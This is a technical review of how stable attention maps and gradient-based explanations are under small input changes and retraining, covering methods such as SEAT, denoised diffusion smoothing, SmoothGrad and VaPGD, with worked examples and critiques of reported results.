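They also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, altering the word embeddings during training made the predictions far more robust to faint noise, but the JSD of the attention weights rose from 0.010 to 0.510. If these figures are right, a model's predictions can become more robust while its attention map becomes less stable.

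### A substitute for ordinary attention

SEAT stands for "stable and explainable attention". It replaces the ordinary weights w with new weights w̃ that should meet three conditions for every text:

1. The prediction with w̃ is close to the prediction with w.
2. The k words with the largest weights are mostly the same in w̃ and w.
3. Adding any small change δ to w̃ hardly changes the prediction.

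To find such weights, Hu and colleagues minimise the average over the training texts of

D(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₁ max D(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ)) + λ₂ L(w, w̃)

where y is the prediction, D measures the difference between two predictions, and the maximum is over all δ up to a set size. Each training step first searches for the δ that changes the prediction most, then adjusts w̃ to reduce the whole sum. They set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 1,000 and k to 7.

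The last term, L, is a substitute for the overlap between the top k words. The overlap jumps as words enter or leave the top k, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L adds up the absolute differences in weight over the top k words of w, does the same over the top k words of w̃, and divides the total by 2k. Suppose w is (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), w̃ is (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and k is 2. The differences are 0.1 + 0.1 over the first two words, which lead in w, and 0.1 + 0.15 over the first and third, which lead in w̃. L is therefore 0.45/4, or about 0.11. Training with L produced a 93% overlap between the top seven words on SST and Rotten Tomatoes.

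Despite its name, the third condition limits only how much the prediction changes when the attention weights change, not how much the weights change when the text changes. A model that ignored its attention weights would satisfy it. In the journal version, *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a second definition, SEAT++, to make the interpretation itself more stable. They report that attention under both definitions is more stable than ordinary attention, again on recurrent networks, BiLSTMs and BERT.

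In the 2022 results, noise barely changed SEAT's weights. For BERT, the JSD was between about 0.000000002 and 0.00003, and the results for the recurrent networks were similarly tiny. But a JSD near zero does not guarantee a stable ranking. If two words have weights of 0.501 and 0.499 and then swap them, the JSD is only 0.000002, although the top word has changed. So if SEAT's weights are nearly equal, their order could still change under noise. Measuring rank correlation or top-k overlap before and after adding noise would show whether it does.

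SEAT's JSD values are identical to the last printed digit whether one, two or three words are replaced with synonyms, and they also equal its values for embedding noise of 0.05. The same is true of the other alternatives to ordinary attention. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same numbers throughout, so the paper gives no reliable evidence that SEAT is more stable under rewording.

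The loss in accuracy seems small. With BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.912 to 0.907 on SST, from 0.845 to 0.841 on Rotten Tomatoes and from 0.721 to 0.713 on the emotion tweets, but rose from 0.493 to 0.545 on the hate-speech tweets. With the recurrent networks, the largest drop was 0.007. All these scores may be somewhat too high, because Hu and colleagues used the test texts to decide when to stop training.

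SEAT also did better on tests of faithfulness. On SST with BERT, removing the words with the largest weights lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.003 for ordinary attention and 0.497 for SEAT. If the two maps share most of their top words, then mostly the same words were removed in both tests, and the difference must come largely from how the two models use those words. SEAT would then be a changed model that relies more on its top words, so its map could not be a better explanation of the original model.

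### Heatmaps from vision transformers

Researchers have tested vision transformers with slight changes to the pixels, like those used to test gradients on photographs. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called denoised diffusion smoothing. It adds random noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to the vision transformer. Repeating this with fresh noise and combining the results should remove the effect of any small, carefully chosen change to the pixels.

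In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) independently repeated part of the work. They altered each pixel value by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, using a standard search for changes that make a classifier err. They then marked every pixel with an above-average heatmap score as part of the object and compared the result with object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the share of pixels correctly marked as object or background for ViT and for DeiT, a closely related model. Transformer Attribution is an earlier method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention gradients with relevance propagation.

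| Heatmap | ViT, original image | ViT, altered | ViT, altered and denoised | DeiT, altered | DeiT, altered and denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

For ViT, the search lowered the scores by 0.04 to 0.07, and denoising recovered more than half of the loss. For DeiT, denoising greatly helped Transformer Attribution, did not help rollout and made raw attention worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that denoising may mainly help methods that use gradients, but rollout uses none and improved as much as Transformer Attribution did on ViT.

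These scores measure stability only indirectly. A heatmap can move from a dog's head to its tail and keep the same score, because both lie inside the outline. Agreement with a hand-drawn outline is also closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. And because the search for alterations targeted the classifier, some altered images probably received a different label.

The scores in the original paper are less useful as evidence because, as Kurek and colleagues point out, they rise in almost constant steps. In the main table, each method usually scores exactly 0.02 more than the one before it, the DeiT model scores 0.01 more than ViT, and Swin scores 0.01 more than DeiT. Only two of the 144 values depart from this pattern. The new measurements are not this regular, and they place rollout close to the best method, though it ranked second to last in the original paper. The original team told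 Kurek and colleagues that newer code existed but did not provide it.

The method is also slow, although Hu and colleagues call it efficient, at about 0.32 seconds of denoising per image. In the reproduction, explaining all the photographs with Transformer Attribution took 57 minutes without denoising and just over ten hours with it. The reproduction used two noisy copies per image, whereas the original paper mentions repeating the step as many as 100,000 times.

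Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. They call a vision transformer faithful if, for every change to the image up to a given size, the top k patches overlap by at least a set share and the predicted probabilities stay close. Kurek and colleagues object that this defines robustness more than faithfulness. They could not verify the two main theorems as stated, and proposed corrected versions. Their corrected theorem about noise also contains a mistake, because it sets an upper limit on the noise where its proof requires a lower one. Even a sound guarantee would cover only the transformer together with its denoiser, so the stable heatmap would not describe the transformer used alone.

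A bachelor's thesis, Calixto (2025), *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, compared heatmaps before and after small changes to the pixels. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, usually with a vision transformer to process the image. Calixto measured the change in each heatmap with Spearman's rank correlation and the overlap of the top 100 pixels, among other measures, and plotted it against the change in CLIP's score to show when the output changed too. Of the nine explanation methods tested, raw self-attention and RISE, a model-agnostic method, were among the unstable ones. Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery, both designed for CLIP, were more stable.

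### Different copies of one language model

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured a transformer's attention while changing the model and keeping the text the same. Most of their work concerns tabular data with strongly correlated columns, where retraining can reverse which of two columns ranks as more important. They suspected that neighbouring words such as "very" and "good" might behave similarly, because both carry information about the same sentiment.

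One study scored each token in ten sentences by the average attention it received across all heads and layers of DistilBERT. It then compared how different copies of the model ranked each pair of adjacent tokens by this score, and called a pair unstable if the ranking flipped more than 10% of the time.

| Copies of DistilBERT | Unstable pairs | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five, trained on SST-2 for one pass through the data | 14.5% | 0.956 |
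| Five, trained on SST-2 for three passes | 14.5% | 0.965 |
| Ten, with random noise added to the model's parameters | 88% | 0.637 |

With only five trained copies, one copy that disagrees is enough to exceed the 10% threshold, so all five agreed on the order of more than 85% of the pairs. The rankings of whole sentences were also nearly the same. But the copies disagreed on some pairs that a reader would care about, such as "not" and "bad", so the attention map of one trained copy is not a reliable way to tell which of those two words mattered more.

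The 88% figure has little bearing on ordinary retraining, because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, while training on SST-2 changed the parameters by only about 0.001. Caraker and colleagues treat the noisy copies as a sample of all the models that would work about equally well, which is reasonable only if the noise left the copies' predictions intact. They call the test preliminary and do not claim that their theorem extends to attention. The test also does not show how much new wording would change the map, since every copy processed the same ten sentences.

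## Why do small changes have such effects, and is the explanation or the model at fault?

A gradient heatmap shows the slope of the model's score with respect to each part of the input, and this slope can differ between two nearly identical inputs even when their scores are almost the same. If the score is pictured as altitude, the two inputs can lie on opposite sides of the bottom of a narrow valley, where the ground slopes in opposite directions at almost the same height.

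### How fast a gradient changes

Second derivatives measure how quickly slopes change. They form a matrix H, the Hessian, whose entry H_ij is the rate at which the derivative for input i changes as input j changes. Ghorbani and colleagues start their analysis from the approximation

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where S is the score and δ is a small change to the input x. A linear model, S = w · x, has the gradient w everywhere, so H is zero and the heatmap never changes. A gradient can only be unstable if the model is non-linear.

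The score itself changes by about ∇S · δ + ½ δᵀHδ. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the first term is zero. The second is quadratic in δ, so making δ ten times smaller makes the change in the score 100 times smaller but the change in the gradient only ten times smaller. For small changes in such directions, the heatmap changes much more than the score.

Replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and H can vary between the old and new embeddings, so the exact change in the gradient is δ multiplied by the average of H between them. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so H is zero inside each piece and the gradient jumps at the borders. To search for harmful changes, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced these units with a smooth approximation, and the changes they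 found also worked on the original network.

### One unit with many inputs

The simplest non-linear model in their analysis is a single unit, S = g(w · x), where g is a curved function. Its gradient is g′(w · x) w, and a small change δ alters this by about g″(w · x)(w · δ) w. Dividing the change in each feature's score by the score itself gives

relative change = (w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The more inputs there are, the larger w · δ can be. Suppose w has length 1 and each input changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight. Then w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With d equal weights of 1/√d, this is ε√d, which is 10ε for 100 inputs and about 390ε for the 150,000 input values of an ImageNet photograph. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and w · δ is typically about ε however many inputs there are.

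This partly explains why changes found by search damaged the heatmaps of photographs much more than random noise did. It also fits the greater stability on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 input values and thus a factor of about 55 instead of 390. But equal weights are the extreme case. If a few weights dominate, the sum stays close to 1 and the number of inputs hardly matters.

But the single unit cannot explain a changed heatmap. The relative change does not depend on the feature i, so every feature's score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also scale each heatmap to sum to 1, which would make the two heatmaps identical. In addition, the input change that alters this gradient most also alters the prediction most.

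A changed ranking needs at least two units. For S = Σ_j v_j g(w_j · x), the gradient is

∇S = Σ_j v_j g′(w_j · x) w_j

Each unit contributes its own pattern of weights w_j to the gradient, and a small input change can strengthen one pattern while weakening another. If the patterns are at right angles, the gradient changes most when the input moves along a single pattern. The score changes most when the input moves along the gradient, which mixes all the patterns. A small input change can therefore alter the explanation while leaving the prediction mostly unchanged.

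Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result mainly shows that the two are largely unrelated. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports results consistent with this. When faint noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network's accuracy fell mildly, while the correlation between the explanations before and after the noise fell sharply.

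### Two inputs with the same score and opposite gradients

A function of two inputs is enough to show the whole effect:

S(x₁, x₂) = (1/100) log(exp(100x₁) + exp(100x₂))

x₁ and x₂ could be the strength of the evidence from "tedious" and "dull" in a film review. S is a smooth version of the maximum, so the model bases its output on whichever evidence is stronger.

| Input | Score S | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
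| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.003 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| (0.995, 0.995) | 1.002 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.003 | (0.27, 0.73) |

The first and last inputs differ by 0.01 in each number and have the same score, because S is symmetric in its two numbers. Yet the gradient ranks "tedious" first at one input and "dull" first at the other. At the first input, the entries of H are about 20 and −20, so the predicted change in the gradient, Hδ, is (−0.39, 0.39). The actual change is (−0.46, 0.46), slightly more because H is larger at the tie between the two inputs.

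This effect requires both a near-tie between the inputs and the sharpness produced by the factor of 100. At (1.05, 0.95), where the inputs are further apart, the gradient is almost exactly (1, 0), and the same small change leaves it there. With a factor of 1, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) would be (0.5025, 0.4975). Swapping the inputs would still reverse the ranking, but nobody would see a difference in the colours of a heatmap. Rank correlation would count this reversal as just as bad as the one with a factor of 100.

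Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives about (0.62, 0.38) at the first input and (0.38, 0.62) at the last, so the ranking still reverses. The change is about half as large as for the plain gradient, because the paths from the baseline to the two inputs start at the same point and move apart gradually. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients was the hardest of their three methods to alter.

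### Why attention weights can change quickly

The derivative of S with respect to x₁ is exp(100x₁) / (exp(100x₁) + exp(100x₂)), which is a softmax. If an attention head computes scores of 100 and 99 for two tokens, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and swapping the scores swaps the weights.

The amplification happens when the model computes the attention scores, before the softmax. Each score is a dot product of a query and a key, and both depend on the input, so long vectors can turn a small change in one token into a large change in its scores. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the softmax then changes the weights by at most half as much as the scores changed, measured as the distance between the lists before and after.

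*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that this amplification has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, one token's vector is zero, so all its scores are zero and it attends equally to every token. If the other tokens are far apart, a slight change to its vector is enough to shift the weights strongly towards some of them.

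Suppose an attention head has three tokens, each a single number (0, 10 and −10), and the score of a pair is the product of its numbers. The first token's three weights are equal, so its output is the average of the tokens, 0. If this token rises to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, its weights become 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output rises to 5.8. The output changes 58 times as much as the input, and one weight doubles. For very small changes, this factor is the variance of the tokens plus 1/n for n tokens, which is 67 here. If the other two tokens were 100 and −100, it would be 6,667.

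In a trained transformer, LayerNorm rescales vectors before they enter attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that this confines each vector to a region whose size depends only on the layer's learned parameters. Before the learned rescaling, for instance, a vector of 768 numbers has a length of at most about 27.7. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a bounded region, and Castin and colleagues proved that it is at most a constant factor times the square root of the number of tokens.

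They also measured the local value, the most that a tiny change around a given text can be magnified, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so doubling a text would raise it by about 19%. In the worst case, which specially constructed inputs did reach, it grows with the square root, or by 41% per doubling. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than the square root, apparently because longer texts also led to longer vectors.

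Castin and colleagues' bound takes no account of how a head distributes its attention. The bound of Yudin and colleagues does:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ max_i ‖diag(p_i) − p_i p_iᵀ‖)

J contains the derivatives of the head's output, X contains the input vectors, and P contains the attention weights, where p_i is the set of weights from token i to the others. W_V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices. The double bars stand for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The last factor, the sensitivity of the softmax, depends only on the attention weights.

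| Attention weights of one token | Sensitivity of the softmax |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights for 200 tokens | 0.005 |

Attention weights are most sensitive to small changes when a token divides its attention evenly between two others, and least sensitive when one token gets nearly all the attention or all tokens get the same amount. An attention sink that takes almost all the weight should therefore make a head more stable, though Yudin and colleagues say this only partly explains sinks. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, their bound was closer to the measured values than earlier bounds were in every head and layer of a large vision transformer. It is still an upper limit, and a head at a two-way tie may change little if its query and key matrices are small. A near-tie may also explain why retrained copies of DistilBERT disagreed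 on whether "not" or "bad" received more attention.

None of these bounds guarantees a stable gradient heatmap, because they limit how fast a layer's output changes, not how fast its gradient changes. The function S has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. But between the two inputs in the example, its gradient changes by 46 times that distance.

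### The case for blaming the network

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the heatmaps differ before and after a small input change because the network itself is fragile, and that their results do not show the explanation methods to be broken. A gradient is supposed to measure how the network responds to tiny changes at one particular input, and it does so correctly for both the original and the changed input.

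The first part of this argument is right for S. At (1.00, 0.99), raising x₁ by 0.0001 raises the score by 0.000073, and at (0.99, 1.00) the same step raises it by 0.000027. Both increases match the gradients at those points. A method that gave the same slopes for both inputs would be wrong about at least one.

A fragile explanation does not necessarily mean that the model is defective. Judging a review by the stronger of two pieces of evidence is sensible, and the score barely reacts to small changes in the input. The only fragile result is which of the two words would affect the score more if changed by a tiny amount, because when the words are nearly tied in strength, a small change in the input can reverse the answer.

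*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes a model's sensitivity from its explanation's sensitivity and notes that either can be greater. If the model's output changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change too, which the paper treats as an unavoidable trade-off. The more interesting case is an explanation that changes even though the model is robust, as happens with S, whose explanation is still correct.

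In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observe that most explanation methods are unstable even when the underlying model is robust. This does not prove that the methods are at fault. A robust model is one whose outputs hardly change, and S shows that its slopes can still change rapidly.

### The case for blaming the explanation

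Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why an explanation should hold for a neighbourhood of an input. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly the same near that point. People should also be able to use the explanation in place of the complex model for similar inputs.

The gradient at (1.00, 0.99) gives a good estimate of the model's score at (0.99, 1.00) but is badly misleading about which word matters. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a score of 0.999 there, against a true score of 1.003, an error of less than half a percent. But someone who reads that "tedious" counts nearly three times as much as "dull" will wrongly expect the same of the next, almost identical review.

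The average gradient over the line between the two inputs is (0.5, 0.5). For most readers, "both words count about equally" is a better summary than either original heatmap, although it is less accurate about tiny changes at each point. It also doesn't show saturation, where setting either input to zero barely lowers the score but setting both to zero lowers it by almost 1.

The size of the neighbourhood also has to be chosen, and a large one can hide real differences. In the decision tree from *ExSum*, an average over inputs on both sides of the threshold would mix features from two branches, although the model used only one branch for each input. *ExSum* grants that erratic behaviour is harder to understand because it makes general patterns harder to find. It therefore treats stability as part of how understandable an explanation is, and correctness as a separate property that often conflicts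 with understandability.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede much of this. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the relevant noise varies from picture to picture. A developer looking for errors needs to see the noisy pixels, even if they make the heatmap unstable. But someone trying to understand the model and its subject matter needs to see the features the model uses consistently. For that purpose, they say, the explanation may even have to be more stable than the model.

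On this view the dispute is largely about what an explanation is for, and heatmaps rarely come with a stated purpose. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that people may see an unstable explanation as proof that a model is unfair and reject the whole system. A stable explanation should not reassure them either. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that developers can build models whose explanations look harmless but conceal what the models rely on.

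### Can a test separate the method from the model?

Kiourti and colleagues argue that a stability test should reveal the weaknesses of the explanation method and not those of the network, so they compare only inputs with similar output scores. This condition removes one source of confusion, but it cannot show whether the method or the network is at fault. The two inputs of S have identical scores and would pass any such filter, so the test would count the whole change as a weakness of the gradient method, even though the change comes entirely from the shape of the function.

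Agarwal and colleagues define three measures of instability, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. With plain distances instead of their relative ones, the first ratio is 46 for the two inputs of S. The second is 0.46 if the internal representation is taken to be the scores 100x₁ and 100x₂. The third requires dividing by zero because the output doesn't change. The same pair of explanations can therefore look very unstable, quite stable or infinitely unstable, depending on the measure.

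A different approach is to test several explanation methods on each of several models. If instability came only from the models, their order of stability should be the same under every method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) tests this with three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays. It compares heatmaps from two stages of training, so the model changes while the images stay fixed. It uses only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows the area that both heatmaps highlighted, divided by the area that at least one highlighted. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients in different ways to weight a network's internal image maps.

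| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last under both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. Stability evidently depends on both the model and the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting sensibly advise naming the method when claiming that a model's explanations are stable, and testing several methods before making a general claim. Otherwise a company could report InceptionV3's LayerCAM result and omit its lower ranking under Grad-CAM++.

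### Advice that has to jump

Some people want an explanation so that they can change the outcome. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys methods that show how an input would have to differ to get another result. It cites Hancox-Li's 2020 argument that explanations for similar inputs should not differ radically if they are to justify a decision. For example, two applicants with nearly the same finances would reasonably expect nearly the same advice.

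Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that an attribution method cannot always be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method is recourse sensitive if a person who follows its scores always gets the desired outcome whenever that outcome is within their reach. It is continuous if its scores never jump when the input changes gradually. For any reasonable definition of the desired outcome, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

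One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let *b* be the person's brightness minus the background's. The website accepts the picture if b² is at least 1, and the user can change *b* by at most 1. At b = 0.1, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so the only useful advice is to make the person brighter. At b = −0.1, it is to make the person darker. If a method's advice changed gradually between these two points, it would have to be "change nothing" at some point in between, and the website would reject the unchanged picture.

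The model here is a simple quadratic function that nobody would call fragile. Linear models do not have the problem, and Fokkema and colleagues give conditions under which some other models avoid it too. They also suggest giving the user several attributions at once, which here would mean "brighter or darker". The theorem shows that not every jump is an error, but it concerns advice on how to change an outcome, so it does not show that an explanation which only describes the model must jump.

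### Noisy text and uncertain models

If unstable explanations reflect something about the model, they might serve as a warning. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) studied this possibility in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, using versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT with 110 to 350 million parameters. The models classified film reviews, tweets and posts that might contain hate speech.

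The researchers altered between 5% and 95% of the words in seven ways. Some changes were realistic, such as synonyms and typos from hitting a neighbouring key, while others were harsher, such as replacing words with a mask token or spelling "intelligent" as "1n7311193n7". They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input) and one other gradient method. They measured stability as the Pearson correlation between the heatmaps before and after changing 5% of the words.

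The kinds of noise that lowered accuracy most also tended to change the heatmaps most. Synonyms and typing slips had little effect on either, while digit spellings and special tokens had a large effect on both. The effects also differed between models, in similar ways for accuracy and heatmaps. On the tweets, for example, the mask token was especially harmful to both ELECTRA's accuracy and the stability of its heatmaps.

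The models' uncertainty was a poorer guide. Marjanović and colleagues measured it from the spread of the predicted probabilities and by running each model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither measure rose much when digit spellings sharply reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews. The researchers therefore propose that an unstable heatmap can indicate problems that don't show up in the model's confidence.

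This supports Ghorbani and colleagues' view that the instability comes from the network, but less strongly than it seems. The stability measure did not require the prediction to stay the same. If noise changes the predicted label, a heatmap for the new label should look different, so some of the link between accuracy and stability comes from the measure itself. The pattern also comes from comparing kinds of noise, and the study does not test whether an unstable heatmap for a given text predicts an error on that text.

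The film reviews are weak evidence. Only 62 had the human annotations the study needed, and texts with fewer than 20 words stayed unchanged at the 5% level. Some of the synonym replacements also changed the meaning. In one example, "an artful intelligent film" became "an disingenous sound film", which turns praise into something closer to an insult.

Other results show that the explanation method also matters. Integrated gradients was the most stable method for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but SmoothGrad was more stable for GPT-2. However, SmoothGrad's heatmaps for GPT-2 agreed poorly with the words that human annotators had marked, even before any noise was added, and they changed too little under noise to show which kinds harmed the model.

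Uncertainty also did not reliably indicate when a heatmap was plausible. With noisy texts included, the correlation between the second measure of uncertainty and the heatmaps' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.38 to −0.07 for film reviews, depending on the model and method. For the hate-speech posts it ranged from 0.10 to 0.45, so the heatmaps tended to be more plausible when the model was less certain. Marjanović and colleagues suspect that training on messy social media posts taught the models to find the important words despite the noise. The figures for OPT are less trustworthy because the paper gives identical correlations for two different pairs of methods on all three datasets.

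A warning based on unstable heatmaps would also raise false alarms. When "tedious" and "dull" are nearly tied, the gradient reverses their ranking while the score stays the same. But a review with two equally strong reasons for its label is probably one of the safer ones to classify.

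## Can gradient attributions be made more stable?

A gradient can be unstable and still correct, as in the near-tie between "tedious" and "dull". Getting a steadier heatmap therefore requires either measuring something else about the model or using a different model. Researchers have tried both, but they have not always checked that the steadier scores were still faithful.

### Looking at a neighbourhood instead of a point

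*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the best-known remedy, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S(x + ε_k)

Here S is the model's score, n is the number of copies, and each ε_k is fresh noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For photographs, σ is usually 10–20% of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, according to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The same averaging works for other gradient methods, including integrated gradients.

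With enough copies, the result approaches the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for x is the average of S over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore measures how fast the score changes on average near the input. The larger σ is, the less this average rate can change when the input moves a given distance. If every derivative of S lies between 0 and 1, moving the input by a distance d changes each smoothed derivative by at most about 0.4d/σ.

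Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, replaced the single gradient with a series of small steps. Their method, VaPGD, borrows from projected gradient descent, a standard search for inputs that make a classifier err. It starts from the text's embeddings e and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the score for the predicted label fastest:

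e⁽ʲ⁾ = P(e⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ − α∇S(e⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾))

The number α sets the step size. If a step ends more than a distance ε from the original embeddings, P moves the embeddings back to that distance. After 50 steps, each token's score is the distance its embedding has moved. The scores show how the movement is divided among the tokens when the text as a whole can move at most ε. With a single step, VaPGD ranks the tokens exactly as the plain gradient does.

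The next table shows each method's scores for the smooth maximum S(x₁, x₂) from the example of "tedious" and "dull". Both σ and ε are 0.1, and each pair of scores is scaled to sum to 1.

| Input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VaPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| (1.05, 0.95) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.86, 0.14) |

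Between the first two inputs, each plain gradient score changes by 0.46, while the SmoothGrad and VaPGD scores change by only 0.06. With either of these methods, the two heatmaps would look almost identical, but the ranking still reverses, so rank correlation would not improve.

The last row shows a drawback of SmoothGrad. At (1.05, 0.95), the plain gradient correctly gives "dull" a score of zero, but SmoothGrad gives it 0.24 because "dull" is the stronger word in about a quarter of the noisy copies. That score helps show which words matter in similar reviews, but it hides that the model depends on "tedious" alone at this input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off, with SmoothGrad slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient but much clearer to look at.

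Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, where the gradient reflects how the model responds to impossible images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that almost every SmoothGrad heatmap contains noise from such points, in proportions of up to 12.62%. Keeping the noisy copies within the valid range avoids this for images. This is harder to fix for text, because almost none of the points around a word's embedding correspond to a word.

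*SmoothGrad* judged its heatmaps by how coherent they looked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Yin and colleagues tested faithfulness as well as stability. In their results for BERT on SST-2, VaPGD's fifty steps improved very little on the plain gradient, either in stability under synonyms (correlations of 0.853 and 0.850) or in the drop in the model's output after removing the top tokens (0.373 and 0.371).

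VaPGD may be more useful when the gradient almost vanishes. For "A very funny movie.", the plain gradient gave every token a score of 0.001 or less. VaPGD gave "funny" 0.40, "movie" 0.20 and the other tokens about 0.1 each. Yin and colleagues suspect that the cause is saturation, which small steps can escape because the gradient is larger a short distance away.

### Training the model to have steadier gradients

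The other approach changes the model instead of the gradient method. *SmoothGrad* reported that adding noise to the images during training also made the heatmaps clearer, and that adding it during both training and explanation made them clearest.

A more direct way is to penalise curvature. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits to minimise

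classification loss + λ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

where g is the gradient heatmap and x̃ is a slightly altered image, which a search chooses to change the heatmap as much as possible. The difference between the two gradients is approximately Hδ, the matrix of second derivatives times the change in the input. The penalty therefore reduces curvature in the directions where it would disturb the heatmap most.

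This training needs a smooth activation function, because the curvature of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere and so provides no training signal. Levine and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), whose slope rises gradually. The more general form, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, approaches ReLU as β grows, but its slope can change by up to β/4 per unit of input. Choosing a smaller β therefore makes the gradient more stable even without this training. Limiting the Lipschitz constant helps only if the limit applies to the gradient and not just to the model's output.

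Levine and colleagues also trained a network with standard adversarial training, to keep its labels correct on altered images. They then searched for image changes that would disturb each network's heatmaps and measured what fraction of the top quarter of pixels stayed there. Two unrelated heatmaps would share 25% of these pixels.

| Training | Overlap after the search |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% |
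| Adversarial, for correct labels | 58.5% |
| With the penalty on heatmap changes | Above 80% |

Training on the heatmaps themselves made them much more stable, while making the labels robust hardly helped. Accuracy fell only slightly even with a very large λ, but MNIST is an easy task, and accuracy could fall more on a harder one.

Levine and colleagues did not test faithfulness, but replacing the network is less likely to hide a local dependence than averaging is. The plain gradient is still the exact slope of the new network, though not of the original.

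### Why was an adversarially trained BERT less stable?

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether the model or the explanation method causes unstable attributions, so they included a BERT model made more robust by adversarial training. They ran TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes, on all the SST-2 training sentences and 10,000 AG News articles, then trained BERT on the altered texts with the correct labels. The next table shows the average Spearman correlation between integrated gradients scores before and after changing up to 10% of the words.

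| Dataset and choice of synonyms | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, selected | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SST-2, random | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| AG News, selected | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| AG News, random | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

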